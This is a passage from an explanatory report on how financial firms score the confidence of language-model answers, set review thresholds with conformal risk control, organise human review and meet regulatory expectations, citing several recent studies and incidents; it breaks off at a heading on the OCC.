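The number of reviewers also limits how many answers a person can check. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, includes reviewers' capacity in the routing decision along with cost and risk. If the staff can handle only 200 reviews a day, the firm has to release 100 more answers without review or let them wait. Lonkar also points out that a missing score is not the same as a score of zero, so a firm needs a separate rule for answers without a score.

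### Where the scores come from

One way to test a confidence score is to repeatedly pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one scores higher. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

Many confidence scores are based on the probabilities a model calculates for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If "13", "." and "0" have probabilities of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, the probability of the answer "13.0" is their product, 0.72. Longer answers have lower products, so systems often use an average instead, but formatting can distort it. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models extract the names of people, organisations and places in a fixed format. The models gave the formatting tokens probabilities near 1 whatever the names were,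 so the average stayed above 0.9 on tweets even for wrong answers. Scoring only the tokens in the names raised the AUROC on tweets from 0.63 to 0.72 but lowered it on company filings from 0.84 to 0.80.

Another score compares an answer's probability with and without the retrieved evidence. If including the income statement raises the probability of "13.0%" from 0.1 to 0.8, the model is probably using the statement. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for a detector that includes this comparison. The test used an old model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 200 answers, half of them with planted errors. Token probabilities were not available for Claude 3 Haiku, so Singha had to estimate them, and the AUROC fell to 0.59.

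A system can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask it whether a proposed answer is true and use the probability it gives to "true" as the confidence score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits the true-or-false method to Kadavath and colleagues. Models tend to be overconfident with either method. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on financial charts and documents. When the models were asked how confident they were, 87% to 94% of their wrong answers received more than 80% confidence. With the true-or-false question, 35% to 47% did.

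Repeated-answer agreement is the share of attempts that give the same answer. If a model answers "13.0%" in four of five attempts, the score is 0.8. Agreement exposes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that repeat, such as when a model misreads "fiscal 2025" and answers "12.5%" all five times. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found many repeated errors when models extracted fields from invoices and order forms. The AUROC of agreement was only 0.54 to 0.73, even with five attempts per document. Agreement did better in tests outside finance by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, where it outperformed the other scores on seven of eight datasets. Its highest AUROC, 0.82, was on trivia questions, perhaps because a model that does not know an answer guesses differently each time.

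Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning. The system asks the question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing, such as "$2.4 billion" and "$2,400 million". If group *j* contains a share *pⱼ* of the answers, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ*.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. If eight are 13.0% and two are 12.5%, it is 0.50, and if they split evenly between those two values, it is 0.69. The entropy also depends on the rule for grouping answers. Singha treats numbers within 1% of each other as the same, which would put revenue of $2,400 million and $2,380 million in one group.

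It is still unclear how well semantic entropy works on financial questions. By itself it had an AUROC of 0.50 in Singha's test, but that test used planted errors, and entropy measures variation in the model's own answers. Its AUROC was also close to 0.5 on most of Kotte's datasets, but Kotte grouped answers only if they matched exactly, while the method is meant to group them by meaning.

Retrieval scores measure how well the retrieved passages match the question. A low score suggests that evidence is missing, but a high one can be misleading because last year's report may match just as well as this year's. *FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) proposes combining retrieval scores with contradictions between sources and agreement among repeated answers. A system can also check whether the answer appears in the source. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*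 (Gurram, 2026) found that fields extracted from receipts were right 35 percentage points more often if the software could locate their values in the text. A value such as "2" may appear in many places by coincidence, so Gurram divides the strength of the match by the number of places where the value appears.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. Suppose 600 answers have 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, while 400 have 80% confidence and 60% of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which is 11 points here.

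In tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the methods that needed no training had calibration errors of 25 to 58 points. The researchers also trained small programs to predict errors from the model's internal calculations. The best of these was off by 4 to 14 points, depending on the test.

A firm with enough labelled answers, meaning answers that people have marked right or wrong, can set a threshold on any score that ranks answers well. Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that the score must also be calibrated, which seems too strong. On English document questions, the true-or-false method had a calibration error of 32.5 points, compared with 12.4 for one of the trained programs. But at a 20% error limit, with one threshold for all five models, a firm could release 21.1% of answers using the true-or-false method, compared with 0.6% using the trained program.

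Calibration matters more if a firm calculates the threshold from costs. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost applies with 1 − *p* in place of *e*. With the same figures as before, the firm should review answers below about 87% confidence if an error costs $500, and below about 99.9% if it costs $50,000. A score that is off by four points is accurate enough to use with the 87% threshold, but not with the 99.9% one.

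A firm can improve calibration by replacing each score with the accuracy it has observed at that score. In the example above, it would treat 80% confidence as 60%. The change leaves the order of the scores the same, so it does not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How much a firm can release

Jin and colleagues work at OCBC, a Singapore bank. They combined 34 signals into one score, including whether the print was legible, whether the value appeared where similar documents have it, and whether a second model extracted the same value. The AUROC rose to between 0.91 and nearly 1. The table shows the share of fields that a firm could release while keeping the error rate among them within a target:

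| Documents | Best built-in score, 10% target | Combined score, 10% target | Combined score, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | 7.0% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| Advertising order forms | 2.9% | 70.8% | 41.3% |

The built-in scores are the model's stated confidence and agreement among five attempts. They would have left almost all the work to people.

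Even a perfect score cannot make up for a weak model. If a share *μ* of all answers is wrong and the target among released answers is *α*, Kotte shows that a system has to withhold at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of its answers when *μ* is larger than *α*. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 answers and a 1% target, this is about 4%, or 41 answers. The firm withheld 300 because its score also ranked many right answers low.

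On the real invoices, the open model Qwen3.6-27B got only 51.7% of fields right, so no score could have released more than about 57% of them at the 10% target. The combined score released 39.3% of this model's fields. On the synthetic invoices, the limit was 67% and the combined score released 66.3%, so releasing many more fields would have required a more accurate model.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also found that more accurate models could release more of their answers. At a 5% error limit, Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with about half of its answers on charts released. On English document questions, no model could release more than about 10%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test answers themselves. However, the models had only 8 to 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

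### Conformal risk control

A threshold that worked on past answers may have worked by luck. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that allows for this when choosing the threshold.

The firm starts with *n* labelled cases. It gives each case a loss of 1 if the system would release the answer and the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method needs a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens, and this one qualifies because a stricter threshold never releases more answers. If *R* is the average loss at a given threshold and *α* is the target, the firm picks the lowest threshold at which

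*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The term 1/(*n* + 1) comes from counting the next case as an error, because its result is not yet known. If the next case is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its expected loss is then at most *α*.

With 1,000 labelled cases and *k* released errors, the left side is (*k* + 1)/1,001, so a 1% target allows nine errors. In the example above, the 700 released answers contained seven errors, so the firm could lower the threshold until two more were released. With fewer than 99 labelled cases, it could not release any answers at a 1% target. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 labelled cases.

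This guarantee limits the chance that an answer is both released and wrong, but it does not limit the error rate among released answers. Suppose the score is poor, and the system releases only 100 of the 1,000 answers, and nine of those 100 are wrong. Only 0.9% of all answers are both released and wrong, so the firm meets its 1% target, but 9% of the answers that people receive are wrong. The error rate among released answers is the first rate divided by coverage (here 10%). A firm that reports only the first rate could easily mislead its users.

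The formula does not work directly for the error rate among released answers, because that rate can rise as the threshold tightens. If one of the 20 most confident answers is wrong, releasing only those 20 gives a 5% error rate, compared with 1% for the top 700. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly with losses of this kind, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to cover such losses. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead estimates the error rate among released answers at each threshold, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping this upper estimate within the target.

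The guarantee from conformal risk control also holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is over both the new case and the choice of labelled cases used to set the threshold. A firm with an unlucky set of labelled cases could exceed its target for as long as it uses that threshold.

### What a stronger guarantee costs

Gurram measured the difference between these guarantees on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. By automatic marking, 49% of the fields were right. The target was a 10% error rate among released fields. Gurram split the receipts in half 40 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it:

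| Guarantee | Fields released | Error rate among them | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average only | 32.6% | 9.7% | 45% |
| With 90% confidence, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| With 90% confidence, adjusted for related errors | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| With 90% confidence, by receipt | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row uses a better score than the others, so the guarantee does not explain all of the fall in coverage. The method in the last row limits the average error rate per receipt. It relies on the most realistic assumption, that receipts are independent, but it released nothing in nearly half the splits. Errors on the same receipt, like errors in the same answer, tend to occur together, which roughly halved the information in the labelled fields.

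Gurram also shows that a firm can break its own guarantee by using the same fields to train the score and set the threshold. In that setup, the system released 41.6% of fields with an error rate of 12.7%, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 95% of splits. Training the score on separate receipts lowered the error rate to 9.2%, with 26.6% of fields released. Tied scores caused another failure. If 200 answers have the same score, a threshold can only release all of them or none, and the whole group may contain too many errors.

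Three people checked 149 released fields and found two errors, a rate of 1.3%. Gurram attributes the low rate to the automatic marking, which had counted some correct fields as wrong. But in the audit, only 21% of the receipt fields marked wrong were actually correct, which would lower an error rate of 9.7% to about 7.7%. The rest of the gap is unexplained unless the marking was much less accurate for the released fields.

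### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. More precisely, they assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New kinds of documents, market stress and model updates can all break this assumption.

Zheng and colleagues trained their models and chose all settings on company filings, then tested the models on other text. On filings, 34.3% of sentences had an extraction error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% of sentences with the highest scores. On financial news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25% when the system released only a small share of sentences. On general tweets, about 95% of sentences had an error, and none of the scores could be used to pick out a usefully large group with few errors. The models were small and the tweets were an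 extreme case, but a bank that sets a threshold on annual reports and then uses it on news should expect some increase in the error rate among the answers it releases.

Most invoices and forms at a bank follow templates that the system has seen before. Jin and colleagues' score is weakest on an unfamiliar template because the system has no similar documents to compare it with. They expect the system to send documents with an unfamiliar template to a person and to recognise the template after a few examples.

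Market stress can change the questions as well as the documents. Torres and colleagues warn that calibration from a calm period may fail in a crisis. Suppose the 700 released answers consist of 600 routine ones, with two errors, and 100 about unusual items such as write-downs, with five errors. If a crisis changes the mix to 400 routine and 300 unusual answers, and the error rate for each type stays the same, errors rise from seven to about 16. The error rate among released answers more than doubles, even though the model is no worse than before.

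A model update can change what the scores mean. Gurram ran the same procedure on receipts with two other models, resetting the thresholds for each. The average error rate stayed within the 10% target, but coverage was 16.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.9% for the open model Qwen2.5-14B, about half that of Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different confidence values, and these separated right from wrong answers much less well. A firm that kept its old threshold after such a change would have no guarantee that the error rate would stay within its target. It may also need a different score, since none of the seven that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested was best in more than eight of 20 combinations of model and test.

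Researchers have proposed several ways to repair the guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) weights labelled cases differently, so that recent ones can count for more. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a limit on how far the expected loss can exceed the target, but it depends on how much new cases differ from old ones, which a firm usually cannot measure in advance.

Kotte tested thresholds that were set on one dataset and applied to another. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in also exceeded the target in 14. The model was wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so by the formula above any system would have had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of its answers to meet the target. The error rate never exceeded the target under a monitor that released answers only when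 the evidence showed that the target held. That monitor used feedback on whether every answer was right, including the withheld ones.

Few firms could give a monitor that much information. Reviewers' corrections show which withheld answers were wrong, but not which released ones were, so a firm also has to check a random sample of released answers. Detecting a change in the error rate this way takes time. If 1% of released answers are wrong and the firm checks 50 a day, it finds about 10 errors in 20 working days. If the rate doubles, it finds about 20, which is a clear difference. After five days, however, the expected numbers are 2.5 and 5, too close to tell apart reliably.

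A firm should therefore not wait for the sample to reveal a change it already knows about. When it switches models, it can send every answer to a person until it has enough labelled cases to set a new threshold.

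## What human reviewers catch and miss

Once a system has chosen which answers people see, the result depends on what those people do with them.

### What a proper review involves

Suppose a memo on the company in the earlier examples recommends a loan because operating margin "rose 0.5 points to 13.0% in fiscal 2025, thanks to lower freight costs". The reviewer first opens the annual report, not just the passage the system retrieved, and checks the year, unit, company and definition as well as the digits. They recalculate the margin by dividing 312 by 2,400. Then they test the reasoning by checking whether any document mentions freight costs and whether the company could still repay if the margin fell back to 12.5%.

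To find omissions, a reviewer can start by listing what the memo should cover, such as loans due within a year, and then read it to check for each item. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, tried language models on audit work for a fictional company. The reports were polished, but one did not mention that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might point to weak controls.

Finally, the reviewer records which sources they opened, what they changed and why they approved the memo. Without this record, the firm cannot later tell a careful approval from a quick one. AB, a magazine for accountants, also recommends clearly tagging which information came from AI and which from people.

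At two minutes per claim, checking a memo with 300 claims would take 10 hours. If an analyst's time costs $80 an hour, the $40 review in the earlier examples covers 30 minutes, or 15 claims. A firm that reviews every memo may therefore be checking only 5% of the claims, so the reviewer should start with the claims the decision depends on.

### Experiments with financial documents

Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction*, had three financial analysts answer questions about nine large European banks using the banks' published documents. The analysts answered some questions by hand and others by accepting the first answer from a retrieval system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. At least two weeks later, they returned to the questions they had answered with the system, and this time they could ask it further questions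 or open the documents. An earlier research team had settled the reference answers through several rounds of review.

| How the analysts worked | Answers that agreed with the reference | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 52.9% | 4.0 |
| First AI answer, accepted unchecked | 58.9% | 0.3 |
| AI answer, free to check | 65.9% | 1.2 |

Checking reduced the share of wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.1%, a net reduction of only about 17%. Wrong answers fell from 9 of 38 to 4 of 40 on the simplest questions, but by only about a tenth on the harder ones.

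A strict review would probably do better, since the analysts opened the documents for only 24% of the simplest questions and 38% to 39% of the rest. There were only three analysts, so the results also depend heavily on who they were. The analyst who knew most about banking and least about AI agreed with the reference 73% of the time working by hand, 60% with unchecked AI answers and 67% when free to check them. For the analyst who knew most about AI, the figures were 33%, 68% and 75%.

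*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured error detection more directly, but with members of the public. Each of 2,784 people saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which they had to accept or reject. The researchers planted errors like those that language models make. People caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules.

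Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct figures. In BlackBerry's table, the AI's figure was right, but people had to know two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity to see this. Only 21% handled it correctly. A reviewer who does not know the accounting rules can therefore add errors to a memo as well as miss them.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a rejection involved. People who had to type in the correct value rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with more negative attitudes to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

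Professionals can miss a lot too. Accenture and MIT gave 140 of Accenture's research staff text from ChatGPT to use in two executive summaries. Some saw plain text, some saw likely errors and omissions highlighted, and some also saw correct passages highlighted (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). The group without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. The difference was larger for omissions. People found 17% of them in plain text, 54% when likely errors and omissions were highlighted, and 48% when correct passages were highlighted too, according to *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, a newsletter on the same experiment.

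### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A reviewer of a credit memo can make both mistakes by accepting a wrong margin and assuming that a paragraph without flags has no errors.

Researchers disagree about how much automation bias affects experts at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. The public's results in the emissions test may therefore be a poor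 guide to how credit analysts would perform.

But professionals do not always assess AI advice critically. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases and were no more likely to reject it when it was biased.

Some professionals trust AI too little. In an experiment that Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes, a specialist warned auditors that a client's discount rate was too aggressive. The warning was always the same, but the specialist's reliance on AI varied. According to Gies Business (2026), auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively gave less weight to good AI-based advice. Such a reviewer might also dismiss a correct flag from a verifier model.

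A field experiment on loan decisions suggests that human review works better when people disagree with an algorithm selectively. The algorithm was a predictive model, not a language model, and it was usually right. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), researcher Tian Lu explains that people improved on it by correcting a small number of its mistakes, mainly where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. When people disagreed too often, their decisions got worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped them choose the right cases to correct, without making them disagree much more often.

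### Errors that reached clients and the public

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report it had bought from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, flagged the errors. Deloitte admitted using a language model and, according to CFO Dive, refunded more than A$97,000. In November, Fortune (2025) reported a second case, in Deloitte's work for a government in Canada.

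EY's case involved a wrong figure as well as false references. International Accounting Bulletin reports that EY withdrew a loyalty-scheme study that its Canadian consultants had used to sell cybersecurity services. The study put the loyalty market at $200 billion and then gave the same figure for unredeemed points. It also cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. KPMG withdrew a report in June 2026 after several organisations, including the Swiss bank UBS, said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

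Outsiders found these errors. Any reviewers of the reports almost certainly did not open every source, because they would have noticed the missing papers. But none of these reports was a credit memo or a company filing. A wrong figure in a credit memo usually stays inside the bank, where no outsider can check it, so the public record probably shows only a small and unusual part of the problem.

Surveys suggest that such errors are common, although the surveys come from companies that sell software to finance teams. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports on a Macabacus survey in which 62% of finance professionals believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, though many of them thought only that it had "probably" happened. Yet 85% said they spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before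 it went to a client. In a Workiva survey, covered in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company.

### What is left after software and people have checked

Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong at first, *r* the recall of the automated checks, and *d* the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. (The cost formula at the start used *r* for the reviewer's share.) If the firm corrects everything the software catches and a person reviews everything else, the residual error rate is

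*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong, the software catches 80% of the errors, and the reviewer catches 60% of those the software misses. Of the 500 wrong answers, 100 get past the software and 40 of those also get past the reviewer, so 0.4% of all answers are undetected errors.

If the reviewer instead sees only the answers that the software flags, an error is corrected only when the software flags it and the reviewer catches it, so the residual rate is *p*(1 − *rd*), or 2.6%. A flag shows the reviewer where to look, so *d* may well be higher for flagged answers. But even a perfect reviewer could not correct the 100 errors that the software missed.

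The first formula also assumes that the misses are independent, meaning that the reviewer is just as likely to catch an error the software missed as any other. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the 500 errors are obvious and half are plausible. The software catches 98% of the obvious ones and 62% of the plausible ones, while the reviewer catches 90% and 30%. The averages are still 80% and 60%, but more errors remain:

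| | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| After the software | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| After the reviewer | 0.5 | 66.5 | 67 |

The reviewer now catches only 33 of the 100 errors that reach them, because the software has already removed most of the easy ones. If *ρ* is the correlation between the software's misses and the reviewer's, the residual rate is

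*p*[(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) + *ρ*√(*r*(1 − *r*)*d*(1 − *d*))].

In this example, *ρ* is about 0.28, close to the 0.25 measured between pairs of language models. At worst, the reviewer catches none of the 100.

The incorrect 12.5% margin from the earlier examples shows how a plausible error can pass both automated checks and human review. It passes the recalculation and the verifier, and a reviewer who opens the report finds the two figures used to calculate it in a column headed 2025. Only someone who knows how the company names its fiscal years will notice the error.

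The software can also make the reviewer less careful. If a memo has a green tick beside every figure, the reviewer may treat the ticks as evidence and stop checking the figures. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a related mistake among radiologists, who treated their own information and the AI's predictions as independent when they were not. They also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, although extra information about the patient did.

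In finance, too, reviewers are most useful when they know something the system does not. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses using an AI model's recommendations. Loan officers added more to profits when decisions used more soft information, such as an impression of the owner, which is hard to put into a database. A reviewer who phones the borrower therefore offers a more independent check than one who rereads the passages the system retrieved.

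### Every answer, some answers or two reviewers

The table compares the main review designs, using the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A review costs $40 and catches 60% of errors. The ranges assume that a second reviewer catches between 30% and 60% of the errors the first one missed.

| Who reviews what | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews every answer | $40,000 | 20 |
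| Two people review every answer | $80,000 | 8 to 14 |
| One person reviews the 300 with the lowest confidence scores | $12,000 | 24 |
| Two people review those 300 | $24,000 | 14 to 19 |
| One person reviews 100 at random | $4,000 | 47 |

Reviewing the 300 least certain answers twice leaves fewer errors than reviewing every answer once, and takes 60% as many reviews. This result depends on a confidence score good enough to put 43 of the 50 errors among those 300. No one reviews the other seven errors, which had the highest confidence scores of the 50 and may be the most plausible. Reviewing every answer once would give a person at least some chance of catching them.

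Random sampling removes few errors, but a firm that otherwise reviews only flagged answers needs it to measure the error rate among the unflagged ones. AB magazine recommends a similar combination for matching transactions, in which people resolve those the software could not match and look for errors among those it matched with high confidence.

A second reviewer adds little if they rely on the first. For example, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a US court found AI-invented authorities in a brief that three lawyers were responsible for. One of them said he had received it at the last minute. A bank can make the second review more independent by withholding the first reviewer's comments and giving the second reviewer enough time to read the memo and the source documents.

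### When errors are rare

Reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors, and this can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs checking time against the time lost to a missed error. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to fix, but 600 minutes are lost if it gets through. In this model, if 5% of drafts are wrong, the best choice is to check each one for about nine minutes, which catches 83% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, the best choice is to check each one for about 50 seconds, which catches only 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

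A better model may therefore save time without reducing the number of errors that get through, until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. *d* is also not fixed for a given reviewer, so a firm that halves *p* by buying a better model cannot assume that the residual rate will halve too.

Real people also get bored, and psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). At an error rate of 0.1%, someone who reviews 100 answers a day sees one error every two working weeks on average. The emissions test cannot show how people handle errors this rare, because four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained an error.

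Reviewers who think errors are rarer than they are may check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. People may react differently, but a bank should be sure the figure is right before telling its staff that a system is 99.9% accurate.

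### Keeping reviewers alert

**Planted errors.** In the example above, planting one known error a day among the reviewer's 100 answers would raise the error rate they see from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors planted over 50 days, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The planted errors should resemble those that get past the software, because easier ones would inflate the estimate. The firm also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer misses before someone uses the document. The case for planting errors is stronger as a way to measure detection than as a way to keep reviewers alert, which none of the experiments described here tested.

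Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link beside each figure to the exact table cell makes the figure easy to check. The reviewer should also see the column headings, the note on units and the company's definition of its financial year. Without these, a wrong figure can look correct because it matches the cell.

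Highlighting doubtful passages also helped in the Accenture experiment, but full highlighting slowed people down. Afterwards, the three groups rated their awareness of AI errors about the same, even though highlighting had helped two of them find more errors. The highlighting came from a hypothetical tool, and a real verifier that raises many false alarms might help less.

*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they make a decision before seeing its recommendation. A credit officer could read the accounts and write down the main risks before opening the AI's memo. This takes longer than reviewing a finished draft, so a firm might reserve it for large loans.

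**Time allowances.** Reviewers need enough time to open the sources, but more time does not guarantee a better review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns doctors who examine tissue samples, describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias. In the emissions test, people who took longer caught more errors, after adjustment for other factors, but also rejected more correct figures. A firm could set the allowance by the number of key claims rather than the length of the memo. Twenty key claims at two minutes each would need 40 minutes.

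The bonus in the emissions test had no clear effect, but in an experiment by Jung, performance pay led loan officers to put more effort into screening and removed their bias in favour of men. When officers had help from generative AI, however, they were more likely to follow its suggestions to approve bad loans if the applicant had a male name.

**Approval rates.** If 2% of answers are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer should send back about 12 of every 1,000, plus any correct answers they reject by mistake. A reviewer who sends back only one is almost certainly not checking properly, unless the answers they review are much better than average. Over 100 answers, the expected number is about one, which is too few to judge a reviewer by. A firm should not set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct answers. To find out whether a reviewer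 who sends back more answers is catching more errors, the firm can plant errors and have someone recheck some of the rejected answers.

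## What regulators require

No general rule in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Singapore requires a person to check every figure that a language model writes for a bank or an investment firm. Some laws require human involvement in particular cases, and regulators can penalise firms that break them. A larger body of guidance describes how supervisors would like firms to oversee AI, and it mainly helps firms predict what examiners will ask about.

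| | Binding law | Guidance | When the law calls for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Safety and soundness standards, fair-lending law | Model risk guidance, examiner framework | No general rule |
| US broker-dealers | FINRA's rules on supervision and communications | FINRA's notices and annual reports | Approval of most material sent to more than 25 retail investors |
| EU | Data protection law, AI Act | European Banking Authority's lending guidelines | Some decisions about individuals |
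| UK | Data protection law, senior managers regime | Model risk principles, examples of good practice | When an individual challenges a significant automated decision |
| Singapore | General financial law | Principles and proposed guidelines on AI | No general rule |

### US banks and model risk guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The guidance defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The regulators wanted banks to test whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with what later happened. They also wanted people who had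 not built the model to challenge it and to have enough influence to get it changed.

Language models do not fit regulators' approach to model validation well. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the share of borrowers who default. But a credit memo written by a language model may contain hundreds of claims, few of them estimates, and no later event will show, for example, whether lower freight costs raised the margin. The supplier may also replace the model several times a year, so a careful validation can be out of date by the time the bank finishes it.

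US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, does the same for national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, joined in issuing the new guidance. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

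The new definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. In the systems described earlier, that leaves out the language model that writes the answer and the software that recalculates the margin. But a small statistical program that predicts whether an answer is right probably does count as a model, because it turns data into a quantitative estimate. At a large bank, the guidance could therefore cover the score used to decide which answers people see, but not the language model that wrote them.

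The regulators said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects opinions and would not itself set requirements. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators have signalled the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks still have to deal with its risks.

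Federal safety and soundness standards call for banks to have internal controls suited to their size and risks, and to consider a borrower's overall financial condition before committing to a loan. Regulators can order a bank that falls short to submit a plan for meeting the standards and carry it out, even though the standards are titled "guidelines." A bank that often lent on the basis of misread margins would have trouble meeting them, whether a person or a model made the errors.

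The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, gives borrowers a way to discover some errors. A US lender that turns down a business with revenue above $1 million has to give its reasons in writing if the business asks within 60 days. Suppose the company in the earlier examples asks why it was refused, and the bank replies that its operating margin of 12.0% was too low. The finance director knows that the margin was 13.0% and can point out the mistake. If the bank replies only that profitability was too low, the error may stay hidden. The right to reasons also doesn't help when a wrong figure leads the bank to approve a loan, since a borrower has little reason to question an approval.

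### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

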